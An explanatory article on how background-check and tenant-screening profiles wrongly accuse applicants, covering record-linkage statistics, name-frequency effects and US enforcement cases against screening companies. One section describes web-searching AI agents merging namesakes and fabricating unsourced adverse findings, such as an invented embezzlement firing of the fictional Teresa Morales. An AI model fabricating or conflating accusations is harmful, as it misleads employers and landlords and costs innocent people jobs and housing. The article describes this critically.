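# Misidentification and fabricated findings in AI-compiled applicant and tenant profiles

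## How applicant profiles are compiled and how they come to accuse the wrong person

An applicant profile is a collection of information about a person that a landlord or employer consults before deciding whether to rent to or hire them. It usually covers criminal and eviction records, credit history, past addresses and past jobs. The National Consumer Law Center's *Fertile Ground for FCRA Claims* reports that about 94% of employers and 90% of landlords hire outside companies to run criminal background checks. Some newer products also draw on social media and news, and use artificial intelligence to write up the results.

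An adverse finding is any statement in a profile that counts against the applicant, such as a conviction, an eviction or an allegation of misconduct. Some adverse findings are false. The record may belong to someone else with the same name, or it may be the applicant's own but misstated. If software wrote the finding, it may not be based on any record.

In the United States, the main law on such profiles is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA). The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* defines a consumer report as any communication from a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation or way of living, and that serves as a factor in deciding whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or certain other benefits. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, usually for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information on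 people to supply such reports to others. Background screening companies fit that description, so they must meet the Act's standard of accuracy.

### From the application form to the decision

Teresa Ann Morales, an invented applicant, was born on 14 March 1991 and lives in Columbus, Ohio. She applies for an apartment and a bookkeeping job in the same month. She enters her name, date of birth, Social Security number and address on both forms. Facts like these, which help to tell one person from another, are called identifiers.

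The landlord orders the report on Teresa, but she probably pays for it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Tenant Background Checks Market* (2022) cites a 2022 survey in which 68% of renters paid application fees, which landlords typically spend on screening. A report costs roughly $25 to $35. The Bureau, a federal regulator, suspects that this arrangement affects what goes into the reports, because the landlord is the customer and fears accepting a bad tenant more than losing a good one. That gives a screening company reason to include negative information it has barely verified.

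For the job, the employer must first tell Teresa that it wants a report and get her written permission. It then passes her identifiers to a screening company or sends her a link to enter them herself.

The screening company then searches for court records. No single public database holds the records of all American courts. *Market Snapshot* (2019), an earlier Consumer Financial Protection Bureau study of employment checks, reports that there are more than 13,000 state courts of record, which differ in what they record, the terms they use and how they give outsiders access. A screening company may search its own database, pay to search another company's, or send a "runner" to read files at the courthouse. Much of the data comes from brokers, which buy court records in bulk and update their copies only periodically.

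Cost explains much of this. RealPage, a large tenant screening company, disclosed in court filings that it paid a data broker 22 cents for court records, while verifying them by hand cost $7. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reviewed public material from 17 tenant screening companies and found that only five advertised any manual verification, which some of them may do only when a renter disputes the report or a landlord asks. Practice varies, however. According to *Defining Background Checks*, the University at Buffalo's description of the service it buys as an employer, the screening company HireRight verifies every derogatory database result at the original source before reporting it.

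The search returns records, and the company has to decide which of them are Teresa's, a step called matching. Software compares her identifiers with those on each record and applies a rule. For example, the last name and date of birth must agree exactly, but the first name may differ slightly. Each company sets its own rule, and some rules are loose. In "wildcard" matching, a company deliberately searches on part of a name, such as a first initial and last name. Such a search for Teresa Morales would also return every Tomás and Tina Morales in the database.

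Even a stricter company may lack the evidence to match records reliably. Some courts remove dates of birth or digits of Social Security numbers from their public records to protect privacy, and the screening industry complains that the missing identifiers produce more false matches. A company has to judge how likely it is that two records belong to the same person, and a matching name alone is rarely enough.

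The company then assembles the report. A standard tenant report combines an identity check with credit, criminal and eviction history, and more expensive packages may add income verification, a risk score or a review of social media. According to the National Consumer Law Center, many products compare the retrieved records with the customer's criteria and give the landlord or employer only a recommendation or a code. If Teresa's "decline" is based on another woman's conviction, the landlord never sees the birth date that would have revealed the mistake.

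The last step is the decision. If the employer plans to reject Teresa because of the report, it must first send her a copy and a summary of her rights, then notify her again after it rejects her. The law sets no fixed interval between the two notices. One company told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that it waits seven days, but a screening company generally has 30 days to reinvestigate a dispute. The landlord does not have to warn Teresa in advance, so she may first learn of the finding, and of the company that supplied it, after the apartment has gone to someone else.

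### What changes when an agent searches the open web

A language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots, learns from a very large body of text to produce more text, one likely word or fragment at a time. An agent is a language model that can use tools such as a search engine and a browser to research a request and write up the result, over many steps and with little supervision. Given "Teresa Morales, Columbus, bookkeeper" and a request for anything an employer should worry about, an agent can produce a page of prose in minutes.

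Vendors already sell products of this general kind. StackAI's sales page *Enterprise-Grade Agentic AI for Background Screening & Due Diligence* offers screening teams real-time web search, checks for negative news coverage and standardized risk summaries. Whitebridge.ai, a Lithuanian company, sells AI-written reports on the online presence of private individuals. By August 2025, the company said it had generated 560,000 of them. According to a complaint by the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025), the reports draw on social media and news, and Whitebridge promotes them for hiring decisions. They include "negative press" and a check for crime-related material, according to noyb's *Whitebridge.ai*. The Record's *European AI company's 'reputation reports' are inaccurate and illegal, watchdog claims* reports that noyb also alleges they contain AI-generated inaccuracies. Whitebridge maintains that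 its use of public data is lawful.

It is not clear from such descriptions how much of the searching an agent does in any one product, but these services all use material from the web. A court database has a field for the date of birth, so a missing date is at least visible, whereas a web page has no such fields. A newspaper story may give the defendant's age and town, a forum post only a name, and a photograph no name at all. Screening companies that work with this material look for other links to the applicant. Cyprus Mail's *Your digital past is now part of the job interview* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes tools that tie accounts to applicants through reused usernames, photographs and biographical details. Ferretly, one of these companies, generally alerts the employer once it is at least 70% confident that the material belongs to the applicant, and the employer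 then decides what to do.

Ferretly's threshold is at least a number fixed in advance. A conventional screening company also fixes its matching rule before the search begins and applies it to every applicant, so a regulator can read the rule and object to it. An agent may have no such rule unless its developer imposes one. Without one, it decides whether a page is about the applicant from whatever cues it finds there, and it may decide differently on another day with other search results. A story about a Teresa Morales who kept the books for a charity in Ohio may seem close enough to count as a match, and the finished profile may not mention that the match was ever in doubt.

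If the employer supplied no date of birth, the agent or the service it is part of can look for one on the web or buy it from a data broker, which is called enrichment, before searching court records. If it finds the birth date of a different Teresa Morales, the court search will match that woman's record exactly, and the match will look strong.

A database report mostly copies details such as the court, case number, charge, date and outcome. An agent writes up a profile in its own sentences, and one like "Morales has a history of financial misconduct" leaves out every detail a reader would need to check it. The reader can't tell from the sentence whether it is based on a court file, an anonymous post or nothing at all.

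An agent can still catch errors that a crude name search would miss. It can open the court's own page and read how a case ended, or notice that the woman in the news story is seven years older than the applicant. But somebody has to require these checks, and a fluent summary doesn't show whether the agent did them.

How far the FCRA covers these newer profiles is unsettled. Kulp (2026), in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft*, reported on a class action alleging that the hiring platform Eightfold compiles consumer reports without giving applicants the associated rights. Eightfold denies the allegations and says it does not scrape social media. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI hiring tools violate federal law*, the test is whether a tool assembles or evaluates this sort of information for employment purposes and produces an output that affects eligibility. The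 Act may not apply at all to an employer that does its own research without a screening company.

### Misidentification, fabrication and distortion

Suppose Teresa in fact has no convictions. In 2023 a store accused her of shoplifting and a prosecutor charged her with theft, but the court dismissed the charge four months later. Teresa also has a namesake, a different person with the same or nearly the same name. This woman, Teresa Luz Morales, was born in 1984 and lives in Cleveland, where a court convicted her of fraud in 2021.

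In one version of events, Teresa's profile lists the 2021 fraud conviction. The conviction, court and case number are real, but they belong to someone else with her name. Attaching a real record or event to the wrong person is called misidentification. A screening company can do this through name-only matching, which checks only first and last names. A language model can do it by merging facts about two people, so that one paragraph describes Teresa's career and her namesake's crime. This is called conflation, a term that also covers cases where a model swaps the roles of people in a single source, such as describing the witness as the defendant.

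Because the record exists, someone can compare it with Teresa's details. The middle names differ, and the birth dates are seven years apart. The Federal Trade Commission's *When is an employment background screening company a "consumer reporting agency"?* gives almost this example, citing the reporting of convictions of a person with a different middle name or date of birth as a sign that a company's procedures may fall short. Even if the court has removed the birth date from its public index, the case file may contain an address or another detail that rules Teresa out.

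In another version, the profile includes a false statement that an accounting firm fired Teresa in 2022 for embezzling from a client. The theft never happened, and no court file or newspaper story mentions one by her or her namesake. A language model wrote the statement because it was plausible for a bookkeeper under investigation. An adverse finding that no record or source supports is a fabrication.

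Teresa is in a much harder position. She cannot point to a different birth date on the record, because there is no record. She can ask the employer to search for the embezzlement, but finding nothing proves little when records are spread across thousands of courts and many firings never reach a court. It is more useful to ask where the accusation came from. If the profile cites no source, the employer has only the accusation itself. If it does cite one, someone has to open the page and read it, because the link may be dead or lead to a real article that doesn't mention embezzlement.

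In the remaining version, the profile lists a theft conviction from 2023. The case is Teresa's own, but she was never convicted in it. This is distortion, in which the profile misstates a real record about the right person. An identity check does not catch this error because the name, date of birth and address all match, and a careful employer who confirms them may become more confident in the false statement. Checking the outcome of the case in the primary record exposes the error. The primary record is the original document at its official source, which here is the court's file.

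Profiles can be distorted without a language model. A broker that copied Teresa's case in the month she was charged, and never updated its copy, has a record of a theft charge with no outcome. State databases also lack outcomes for many arrests. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau cites a 2016 survey in which an average of 68% of the arrests in these databases had a final outcome on file. A report that lists only the charge is a borderline case of distortion, since every word in it may be true even though an employer reads it as guilt. Other distortions are clearer. The National Consumer Law Center describes reports that list one arrest several times, and traffic fines that a company has coded as serious crimes. In tenant reports, an eviction case that moved from one courthouse to another can appear as two evictions, and a landlord's filing can appear without the later ruling in the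 tenant's favor.

The errors can also combine. The woman in Cleveland could have been charged with fraud and acquitted, while Teresa's profile reported a conviction. The profile would then be wrong about both the person and the outcome. Comparing birth dates would clear Teresa, but the false conviction would still be in the database and could appear in the next report on her namesake.

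## When two records belong to the same person

An employer has an application from Teresa Morales, and a court has a record of a fraud conviction under the same name. Deciding whether the two records describe the same woman is an example of what statisticians call record linkage. Census offices use it to find people they have counted twice, and election officials use it to compare voter lists. A Social Security number on both records would usually settle the question. Without one, somebody has to combine several weaker identifiers and decide how much agreement is enough.

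### Weights and thresholds

Computers were already linking personal records in the 1950s. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) describes a 1959 project in which Newcombe and colleagues linked 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to a file of 114,471 marriage records. Both files contained family names, initials, birthplaces and some ages, none of them wholly reliable. By combining these details, the program found about 98.3% of the true matches, and only about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

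Most later work builds on Fellegi and Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), which gives each identifier two probabilities. The first, *m*, is the chance that the identifier agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because clerks mistype and people change their names and addresses. The second, *u*, is the chance that the identifier agrees when the records belong to different people. Sex and date of birth both have an *m* close to 1, but *u* is about one half for sex and less than one in ten thousand for a full date of birth, so a shared birth date is much stronger evidence of a match.

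Agreement on an identifier adds a weight of log(*m*/*u*) to the pair's score. Disagreement adds log((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative, and a missing identifier adds nothing. The weight can also depend on the identifier's value. Fellegi's *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage* shows that agreement on a name adds about log(1/*p*), where *p* is the share of people who have that name. Two records that agree on a rare surname therefore score higher than two that agree on Smith.

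This example compares Teresa's application with the Cleveland woman's conviction, using invented frequencies and base-10 logarithms, so a weight of 1 means "ten times as likely". If one American in 1,000 has the surname Morales and one in 250 of those has the first name Teresa, agreement on the name adds 3.0 + 2.4 = 5.4. The birth dates disagree. If 2% of court records have the date wrong, that subtracts 1.7. The middle names, Ann and Luz, also disagree. If this happens in 10% of the pairs that do belong to one person, it subtracts another 1.0. The total is +2.7.

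The score is positive even though the two women were born seven years apart. This pattern of agreement is about 500 times as likely if the records belong to one person as it is if they belong to two people picked at random. But among 250 million adults, the odds that a given record is Teresa's start at 1 to 250 million, or −8.4 on the same scale. Adding the score of 2.7 raises them only to about 1 to 500,000, so a sensible threshold has to be far above zero.

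Fellegi and Sunter's rule links two records if their score is above an upper threshold and treats them as different people's if it is below a lower one. A pair that scores in between is a "possible link", which a person has to examine. The rate of false matches that the user will tolerate determines the upper threshold, and the rate of missed matches they will tolerate determines the lower one. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule leaves fewer pairs undecided for the same two rates.

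Examining the undecided pairs by hand is expensive. A company can avoid this expense by merging the two thresholds into one and accepting more errors, as it does when its reports list every record above a single cut-off. It could instead abstain, leaving the record out until someone finds better evidence.

The theory does not supply the tolerable error rates. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls the choice of thresholds subjective. For an accusation, how high they should be depends on how much worse a false match is than a missed one. Fellegi's tutorial adds that the false-match rate normally has to be far lower than the missed-match rate, because vastly more pairs of records belong to different people than to the same person. Otherwise, wrong links will greatly outnumber right ones.

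Binette and Steorts say that most users skip the weights and apply fixed rules, but they cite several studies in which the probabilistic method did better. A fixed rule requires the same evidence for a common name as for a rare one.

### What loose name matching does to the odds

An exact rule misses a record if a clerk misspelled the name as "Moralez". The usual remedy is fuzzy matching. Some programs count how many letters they must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. Others compare how names sound. Soundex, a coding scheme from the early twentieth century, keeps a name's first letter and turns the rest into three digits. In the British Columbia files, it gave "Ayad" and "Ayot" the same code, A300. Wildcard matching is even looser because it ignores most of the first name.

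All of these raise *m* a little, because they recover misspelled records. They also raise *u*, often by much more, because each added spelling brings in people who really do spell their name that way. A rule can also accept inexact dates of birth. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), cites a federal complaint alleging that RealPage required an exact match only on last name and accepted a "soft" match on first name, middle name and date of birth.

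A complaint published by the law firm Consumer Attorneys shows how such a rule might go wrong. It alleges that a screening company gave Samual Dale Hayes, Jr. the criminal record of Sammy Davis Hayes. The two men shared a birth date, but according to the complaint, their middle names and Social Security numbers differed, and only one was a "Jr." In Fellegi and Sunter's scheme, each of those differences would have lowered the score.

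### How many hits are right

A simple model shows the effect of each identifier. Suppose *N* people share a name, and a fraction *r* = 0.08 of them have one criminal record each, while the rest have none. One of these people applies for a job, and a screening company searches a complete national database. Birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 22,000 days, and there are no clerical errors.

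On average, the search returns *r* of the applicant's own records and λ = (*N* − 1) × *r* × *q* records of namesakes, where *q* is the chance that a namesake matches the applicant on whatever the company checks besides the name. The share of returned records that belong to the applicant is then *r*/(*r* + λ).

| Holders of the name | What has to agree | Namesakes' hits per search (λ) | Share of hits that are right |
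|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Name only | 80 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | Name and birth year | 1.3 | 6% |
| 1,000 | Name, birth month and year | 0.11 | 42% |
| 1,000 | Name and full birth date | 0.004 | 96% |
| 20,000 | Initial, last name and full birth date | 0.07 | 52% |
| 38,000 | Name and full birth date | 0.14 | 37% |

At the invented frequencies above, about 1,000 people in the United States would be named Teresa Morales, so the first four rows apply to her. The fifth row shows a wildcard search for "T. Morales", assuming that 20 times as many people match it. Nearly half of that search's hits are wrong even when it includes a full birth date.

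The last row covers the most common names. The CFPB cites a count of more than 30,000 people named James Smith. For a name that common, an exact match on name and full birth date is more likely to be wrong than right. In a statement accompanying its opinion, the CFPB warned that matching on name and birth date could also lead to mistaken identity.

The value of *r* doesn't affect the result here, because it appears in both the numerator and denominator and cancels out. It no longer cancels if applicants and their namesakes have records at different rates. People who apply for bookkeeping jobs may well be less likely than average to have a record. If 2% of them have one, compared with 8% of their namesakes, the 96% for Teresa's name falls to 85%, and the 37% for the most common names falls to 13%.

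These percentages also combine applicants with and without records. Any hit for an applicant without a record is false, so the relevant measure for these applicants is how often a hit appears. Among people without records, matching on name and full birth date would produce a false hit for about 1 in 275 of those named Teresa Morales and roughly 1 in 8 of those with a name shared by 38,000 people.

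The model leaves out geography. A search of one county's court records covers only the namesakes with records there, which may be a handful, whereas a search of a national database covers all of them. The model also wrongly treats birth dates as evenly spread and independent of the name.

### What voter files show about shared names and birth dates

*One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) measured coincidental agreement between voting records to estimate how many people voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. The researchers started with a commercial file of names and birth dates for about 126 million votes, and had about 104 million after dropping doubtful records. Among these, 763,133 pairs of votes agreed on first name, last name and full date of birth.

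Some of those pairs might be one person voting twice, and the rest must be coincidences. To estimate the coincidences, the researchers counted the possible pairs of votes with the same name and birth year, then multiplied by the chance that two people with that name share a birthday. A hundred people with the same name and birth year make 4,950 pairs, about 14 of which would share a birthday by chance. Subtracting the coincidences for every name and year left about 21,700 apparent double votes, so roughly 97% of the pairs that matched on name and birth date were two different people.

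They then checked the method against the last four digits of Social Security numbers, which two strangers would share only once in 10,000 times. Iowa belonged to a group of states that compared their voter lists, and its data recorded whether these digits matched for some pairs of registrations. Where both registrations had been used to vote, the digits differed in 1,476 pairs and matched in 7, so 99.5% of the pairs were two different people. The statistical model had estimated 99.4% for these states.

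The 97% error rate can't be assumed to apply to criminal records matched by name and birth date, because the rate depends on how likely two records were to belong to the same person before they were compared. When the researchers counted all the matching registrations in Iowa, whether or not anyone had voted with them, the digits agreed in 25,987 pairs and differed in 8,913, so about 74% of those pairs were one person. Both counts used the same identifiers, but true matches were more common among registrations because people often leave an old one behind when they move, while hardly anyone votes twice.

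A screening company therefore can't quote one error rate for "name plus date of birth", because the rate depends on how common the name is and how likely the applicant was to have a record in the first place. The Iowa figures are also incomplete. About 65% of the pairs flagged in 2012 lacked the digits for at least one registration, and the pairs with digits for both may not be typical.

The voter files also show that the simple model overstates how reliable a match is by assuming that dates of birth are evenly spread. Names go in and out of fashion, so people who share a first name tend to be close in age. Some names are also seasonal. Women called June are often born in June, and many Josefinas are born on 19 March, the associated name day. An earlier method that ignored these patterns would have found about 200,000 double votes in the same data, roughly ten times as many, because it mistook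 too many pairs of different people for the same person. If nearly all the women called Teresa Morales were born within one 20-year span, the 96% in the table would drop to 88%.

Some recorded birth dates are placeholders. Election officials sometimes enter the first of a month when they don't know a voter's true birth date. Goel and colleagues found that 14% of the votes they examined had a birthday on the first of a month, when about 3% would be normal. If two records share a placeholder date, the match isn't evidence that they belong to the same person.

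### Why some groups bear more false matches

Sharing a name is much more common in some ethnic groups than in others. Using the 2010 census, the CFPB reported that 26 surnames cover a quarter of Hispanic Americans, compared with 319 for non-Hispanic white Americans. The ten most common surnames in each group account for 16.3% of Hispanic people and 4.5% of white people. Black and Asian Americans also have less varied surnames than white Americans. The CFPB published these figures in an opinion that it withdrew in May 2025, but the withdrawal does not affect the census counts.

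Those figures give a rough value of *u*. Suppose the quarter of each group with the most common surnames is split evenly among those surnames. The chance that two random Hispanic people both belong to that quarter and share a surname is then about 1 in 400, compared with about 1 in 5,000 for two white people. A national search covers everyone with a given name, so the larger white population offsets part of this difference. First names can narrow or widen the gap. The CFPB cites an estimate that more than 25,000 people have each of the names Maria Garcia, Maria Rodriguez, Maria Hernandez and Maria Martinez. In the simple model, when that many people share a name, fewer than half the hits are correct even after a match on full birth date.

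The U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026), which introduces the name data from the 2020 census, reports that surnames still cluster by racial and Hispanic-origin group. It also reports less variety among men's popular first names than among women's, so a man can expect to share his full name with more people than a woman with the same surname.

A fixed matching rule can treat every applicant alike and still produce more false matches for a Maria Garcia than for someone with an unusual name. Weinghting by name frequency would require more evidence to match her records, but only if the frequencies are accurate. *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) notes that surname frequencies vary by place and over time. A national figure will therefore overstate the evidence from a shared surname of Garcia in a town where many people have that name.

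### Twins, aliases and missing birth dates

Adding up weights is valid only if chance agreements on different identifiers are independent. Fellegi and Sunter explicitly assume that when two records belong to different people, a chance agreement on name does not make a chance agreement on address more likely. This assumption fails for families, because relatives share surnames and often addresses, and twins also share a birth date.

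Austin Stuart Fraase was a seasonal worker for the parks district in Fargo, North Dakota, when he applied for a permanent job. His background check listed a speeding conviction that belonged to his twin brother, Aaron Stuart Fraase. The Eighth Circuit's *Fraase v. Advantage Credit Bureau* (2026) describes how the error happened. An employee of the screening company searched the state courts' website for Austin's first name, last name and date of birth. The municipal court had grouped the brothers in one file, which listed "Austin" as another name for Aaron. The law firm Foley & Lardner attributes the grouping to the brothers' similar names and identical birth dates.

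The usual scoring would treat this as an overwhelming match because it would count the shared surname, middle name and birth date as three unlikely coincidences. All three matched because the brothers had the same parents and were born on the same day. Only the first name distinguished them, and the alias in the court's file removed that difference. A second check by the same company repeated the error. Consulting the official source didn't help because the mistake originated there.

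Other evidence weighed against the match. The same report showed a clean driving record, although the company's data vendor did not always receive the state's records. The court's internal system also showed two different driver's license numbers, but nothing established that the company's employees had seen them. The Eighth Circuit held that the company had acted reasonably in relying on the courts' website. Fraase still got the job. In a lawsuit summarized by the screening company JDP (2025), another twin alleged that an employer withdrew his job offer over his brother's charges and did not restore it after receiving a corrected report.

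Aliases also cause false matches for people without twins. A search that ignored aliases would miss some records, because many offenders use more than one name, but each alias gives the search another chance to match a stranger. A record with four aliases can match the holders of five names, so a match to it needs more supporting evidence than a match to a record with one.

Some records lack the information needed to tell whether they belong to the same person. In a case reported by Troutman Pepper (2020), a law firm, a man named Keith Dodgson was applying to coach his son's Little League team. His estranged father had the same name and was on Pennsylvania's sex-offender registry, which gives only a year of birth. A birth year is normally enough to tell a father from his son, but it is much less useful for telling apart strangers of the same age. In the simple model, about 17 of every 1,000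 people with the same name would share any given birth year.

When a court removes the birth date from its public file, it may remove even the year. Fellegi and Sunter note that two people can have identical records because the records contain too few characteristics. A missing date adds nothing to the match score, so a match that would have been 96% reliable with the date is only 0.1% reliable, the same as a match on name alone.

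Other identifiers can make up for much of the accuracy lost when a birth date is missing. If one namesake in 50 shares the applicant's middle name and one in 100 has lived in the same county, requiring both to match brings the share of correct matches back up to 83% for a name held by 1,000 people, provided the two are independent. If the applicant's birth date is missing, enrichment can supply one, but that date may belong to a namesake, in which case its agreement with the court file is not evidence that the record is the applicant's.

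## Same-name errors in tenant and employment screening

In 2020, the news site The Markup reported on Samantha Johnson, a renter whose screening report combined the records of five other women. Five wrong matches are harder to attribute to bad luck than one, and probably occurred because the software compared each record with her application but never compared the records with one another.

US regulators alleged this and several other failures in seven cases against screening companies between 2012 and 2026. All seven cases settled, so no court tested the allegations, and some of the companies dispute them. The complaints still describe commercial matching rules in unusual detail.

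### Rules that accept too little agreement

RealPage's matching rule is the best documented. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2018), the company searched criminal records nationwide from at least January 2012 until September 2017 and required an exact match only on the last name. A first or middle name counted as a match if its first three letters agreed or if it sounded similar. An application from Anthony Jones, born on 15 October 1967, therefore matched the records of an Antonio Jones and an Antoinette Jones with the same birth date. If his application gave no middle name, his first name could also match somebody else's middle name, as with David Antonio Jones.

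The rule for birth dates was loose too. If the names matched exactly, the birth year could be off by one. If a court record gave only part of the birth date, only that part had to match, even when the first names were merely similar. Brianna Smith could match a Brittany Smith whose record gave only the birth year 1967.

These allowances compound one another. In the simple model of name matching, about 6% of hits are correct when a name has 1,000 holders and the search checks only the name and birth year. If looser first-name matching triples the number of people who fit, the share falls to 2%. RealPage did, however, drop most records from states with no link to the applicant or the property, which would remove many strangers' records. It also dropped records with a conflicting middle name or gender, but only if the application supplied those details.

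RealPage paid $3 million, which the FTC called its largest civil penalty against a background screening company up to then. RealPage (2018) admitted no wrongdoing and replied that the FTC had questioned a "minuscule fraction" of its results, that most courts withhold Social Security and driver's license numbers, and that the FTC could not identify any earlier guidance the company should have followed. It had already introduced new matching software in September 2017. Its point about missing identifiers is fair, but its point about guidance is weaker. Two years before RealPage changed its software, the CFPB had ordered another company to improve its matching by middle name, although that order did not bind RealPage.

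The other company was General Information Services (GIS), which together with an affiliate sold more than 10 million reports a year to employers. In 2015, the CFPB found that GIS did not require employers to supply middle names, and that neither company had a written policy for researching people with common names. If Teresa Ann Morales applies as Teresa Morales, only her birth date can show that a record belonging to Teresa Luz Morales isn't hers. The companies also reported dismissed and expunged cases, and listed misdemeanors as felonies.

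Lawyers for the industry thought the order went too far. In Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2015), a blog by the law firm Troutman Sanders, they interpreted it as requiring an exact match on first, middle and last name plus one more identifier. They pointed out that few courts supply Social Security numbers, that some courts enter a middle name as the first name, and that defendants give false names to evade warrants or background checks. A strict rule could therefore let someone with a dangerous conviction take a job in a daycare center.

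The risk of missed matches is real, but the CFPB's summary of the order is less rigid than this reading. It calls for software that distinguishes people by middle name and also recognizes nicknames. When a record is doubtful, a company can have an employee check the court file instead of automatically reporting or discarding the record. The lawyers' argument leaves out this option.

The CFPB's *Complaint* (2019) alleges that until October 2014 Sterling Infosystems, another employment screening company, matched criminal records on two identifiers and counted first and last name together as one of them. Under that rule, a name and a birth date were enough for a match. In the simple model, only 37% of such matches are correct for the most common names.

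Sterling then began requiring a third identifier for applicants with common names. Wrong matches continued into 2016, partly because it had not trained its staff well enough to apply the new policy. It also had to clarify the policy several times. A regulator or employer who read only the written policy would not have known that the errors continued.

A separate Sterling rule allowed a match for male applicants on name and address alone. This is risky for a father and son who share both. Sterling dropped the rule for common names in October 2014 and for other names in June 2015.

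The CFPB also objected to the "high risk indicator" label that some Sterling reports printed beside an applicant's past address, with a category such as psychiatric hospital or correctional institution. The label came from a third party, and Sterling had no procedure for verifying it. Sterling told employers in the reports not to base hiring decisions on this part, but employers could still read it.

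### Conflicts that nobody checked

The FTC's 2012 case against HireRight Solutions was its first against an employment screening company. The FTC alleged that some of HireRight's reports listed convictions of people whose middle name or date of birth differed from the applicant's. In those cases, the record already contained evidence against the match. A matching rule that accepts a record once enough details agree ignores such evidence.

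HireRight paid $2.6 million to settle with the FTC, which had also accused it of reporting expunged convictions and listing the same offense several times. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Obtains Second Largest Civil Penalty Under FCRA*, the settlement requires HireRight to follow reasonable procedures to keep other people's information out of its reports.

The FTC alleged that single RealPage reports contained obvious conflicts, such as people with different names, birth dates, genders or races. Some contained sex-offender registry photographs of several different people. RealPage compiled the reports automatically and delivered them almost immediately, with no procedure for assessing the results.

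AppFolio, which sells software and screening reports to property managers, bought its records from an outside vendor. The FTC alleged in 2020 that AppFolio had no adequate procedure for checking whether the identifiers in those records reasonably matched the applicant, or whether one report mixed records from several people. Some of the records had a completely different name from the applicant's. AppFolio admitted no wrongdoing and maintained that it had designed its matching and filtering for maximum possible accuracy (AppFolio, 2020). It changed its main records provider in about April 2019.

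A reseller like AppFolio can easily check whether two records in a report show different birth dates. If they do, at least one belongs to someone other than the applicant, unless a clerk made a mistake. The check requires no other information about the applicant. It would not identify the wrong record, but it would stop the report from going out until someone had reviewed it.

The three national credit bureaus work under a tighter rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Settles Claims Alleging Tenant Background Screening Company Failed to Use Reasonable Procedures* (2020) describes a 2017 settlement with several states in which the bureaus agreed to require a Social Security number or date of birth before matching a record to a person's credit file. Many smaller companies with varying criteria then held much of the market for criminal and eviction records. An applicant's chance of a false match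 may therefore depend on which company the landlord uses.

Applicants have made similar allegations in private lawsuits. HR Dive reports on a woman who had a conditional offer to work as a cook at Great Wolf Lodge in Maryland. She alleges that the employer withdrew it after Sterling sent another person's criminal record. The other person was of a different race, lived at a different address and had a middle name, which she does not have. Sterling later sent a corrected report, and she received a new start date after reapplying.

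In a class action filed in Florida in January 2026, Natasha Davis alleges that Checkr, one of the largest screening companies, included another person's criminal records in her report. Signegy's *Background Check Errors and the Renters Who Pay the Price* (2026) summarizes the case. Neither the lawsuit nor the summary establishes what matching rule Checkr used.

### One case counted as several

The largest of the settlements concerned errors in eviction records, not name matching. In 2023, TransUnion and its subsidiary TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions agreed to pay $15 million over the records, which they had bought from LexisNexis, a data company. The FTC and the CFPB alleged that the subsidiary reported separate steps in one eviction case as separate evictions and sometimes omitted that a court had dismissed the case. They also alleged that it labeled the sum a landlord had demanded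 as "Judgment Amount", which made it look like a court award, and that some reports included sealed cases.

Matching on more identifiers would not have fixed these errors, because they can occur in a report about the right person. But duplication makes misidentification worse, because a single falsely matched case can look like a long criminal history if the company copies it from several databases.

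Both problems seem to have affected one applicant in the government's case against RentGrow, a Massachusetts tenant screening company. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), filed in July, describes a report that listed 15 criminal charges in seven records. RentGrow found that the applicant did not meet the landlord's criteria. After the applicant replied that none of the records was theirs, all 15 charges came off the report and RentGrow changed its result from denial to acceptance.

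The Department of Justice uses the case as an example of duplication, since several of the charges and records were repeats. But merging the repeats would not have fixed the underlying error, because the remaining entries apparently belonged to someone else. The complaint does not explain why the charges were removed. The supplier may have confirmed that they belonged to another person, or been unable to verify them.

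Other reports contained more obvious duplicates. One listed six records for an applicant who had two. Another showed three evictions instead of two because RentGrow had counted two steps in one case separately. The supplier's data had grouped those steps correctly, but RentGrow discarded the grouping when it formatted its report. This kind of error arises after the last check of the data, so it can occur even when the court record is accurate and matched to the right person.

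### How a data broker can confirm a wrong match

According to the complaint, RentGrow also practiced enrichment by buying past addresses and missing middle names from Accurint, a LexisNexis database, and passing them to the vendors that searched court records for it. In many instances, RentGrow could not have matched an applicant to a record without these additions, especially when the court's file contained few identifiers.

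RealPage had done something similar with credit reports, adding any other names, birth dates or addresses in an applicant's report to the search. The FTC gives the example of Katherine Jones, whose credit report also lists her as Katherine Smith. RealPage would search for criminal records under both names. This finds the records of people who have married or changed their names, but it also exposes Katherine to false matches with every Katherine Smith who fits the other criteria.

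Enrichment is useful when the added details are right. If Accurint had correctly supplied "Ann" as Teresa's middle name, a vendor could have ruled out the conviction of Teresa Luz Morales. Enrichment is dangerous when the broker has mixed two people's files.

Suppose Teresa leaves the middle name blank on her application, and a broker has merged her file with the Cleveland woman's. The broker returns the middle name Luz and an old address in Cleveland. The public file on the fraud case gives no birth date, so before enrichment with the broker's data, only the first and last names match, and the odds that the record is Teresa's are about 1 to 1,000.

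Once the broker's details are added, the middle name and county also match the court record. If one namesake in 50 has that middle name and one in 100 has lived in that county, the odds appear to improve 5,000-fold, to 5 to 1 in favor of a match. But the new details match the court record because both describe the woman in Cleveland, so their agreement is not evidence that the record is Teresa's.

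The calculation fails because it treats the broker's information as a fact about the applicant. It also counts the middle name and the address as separate evidence, although both entered Teresa's file through the same mistake. A screening company could avoid this by recording where each identifier came from. If a match depends on something the applicant never supplied, the company could ask her to confirm it.

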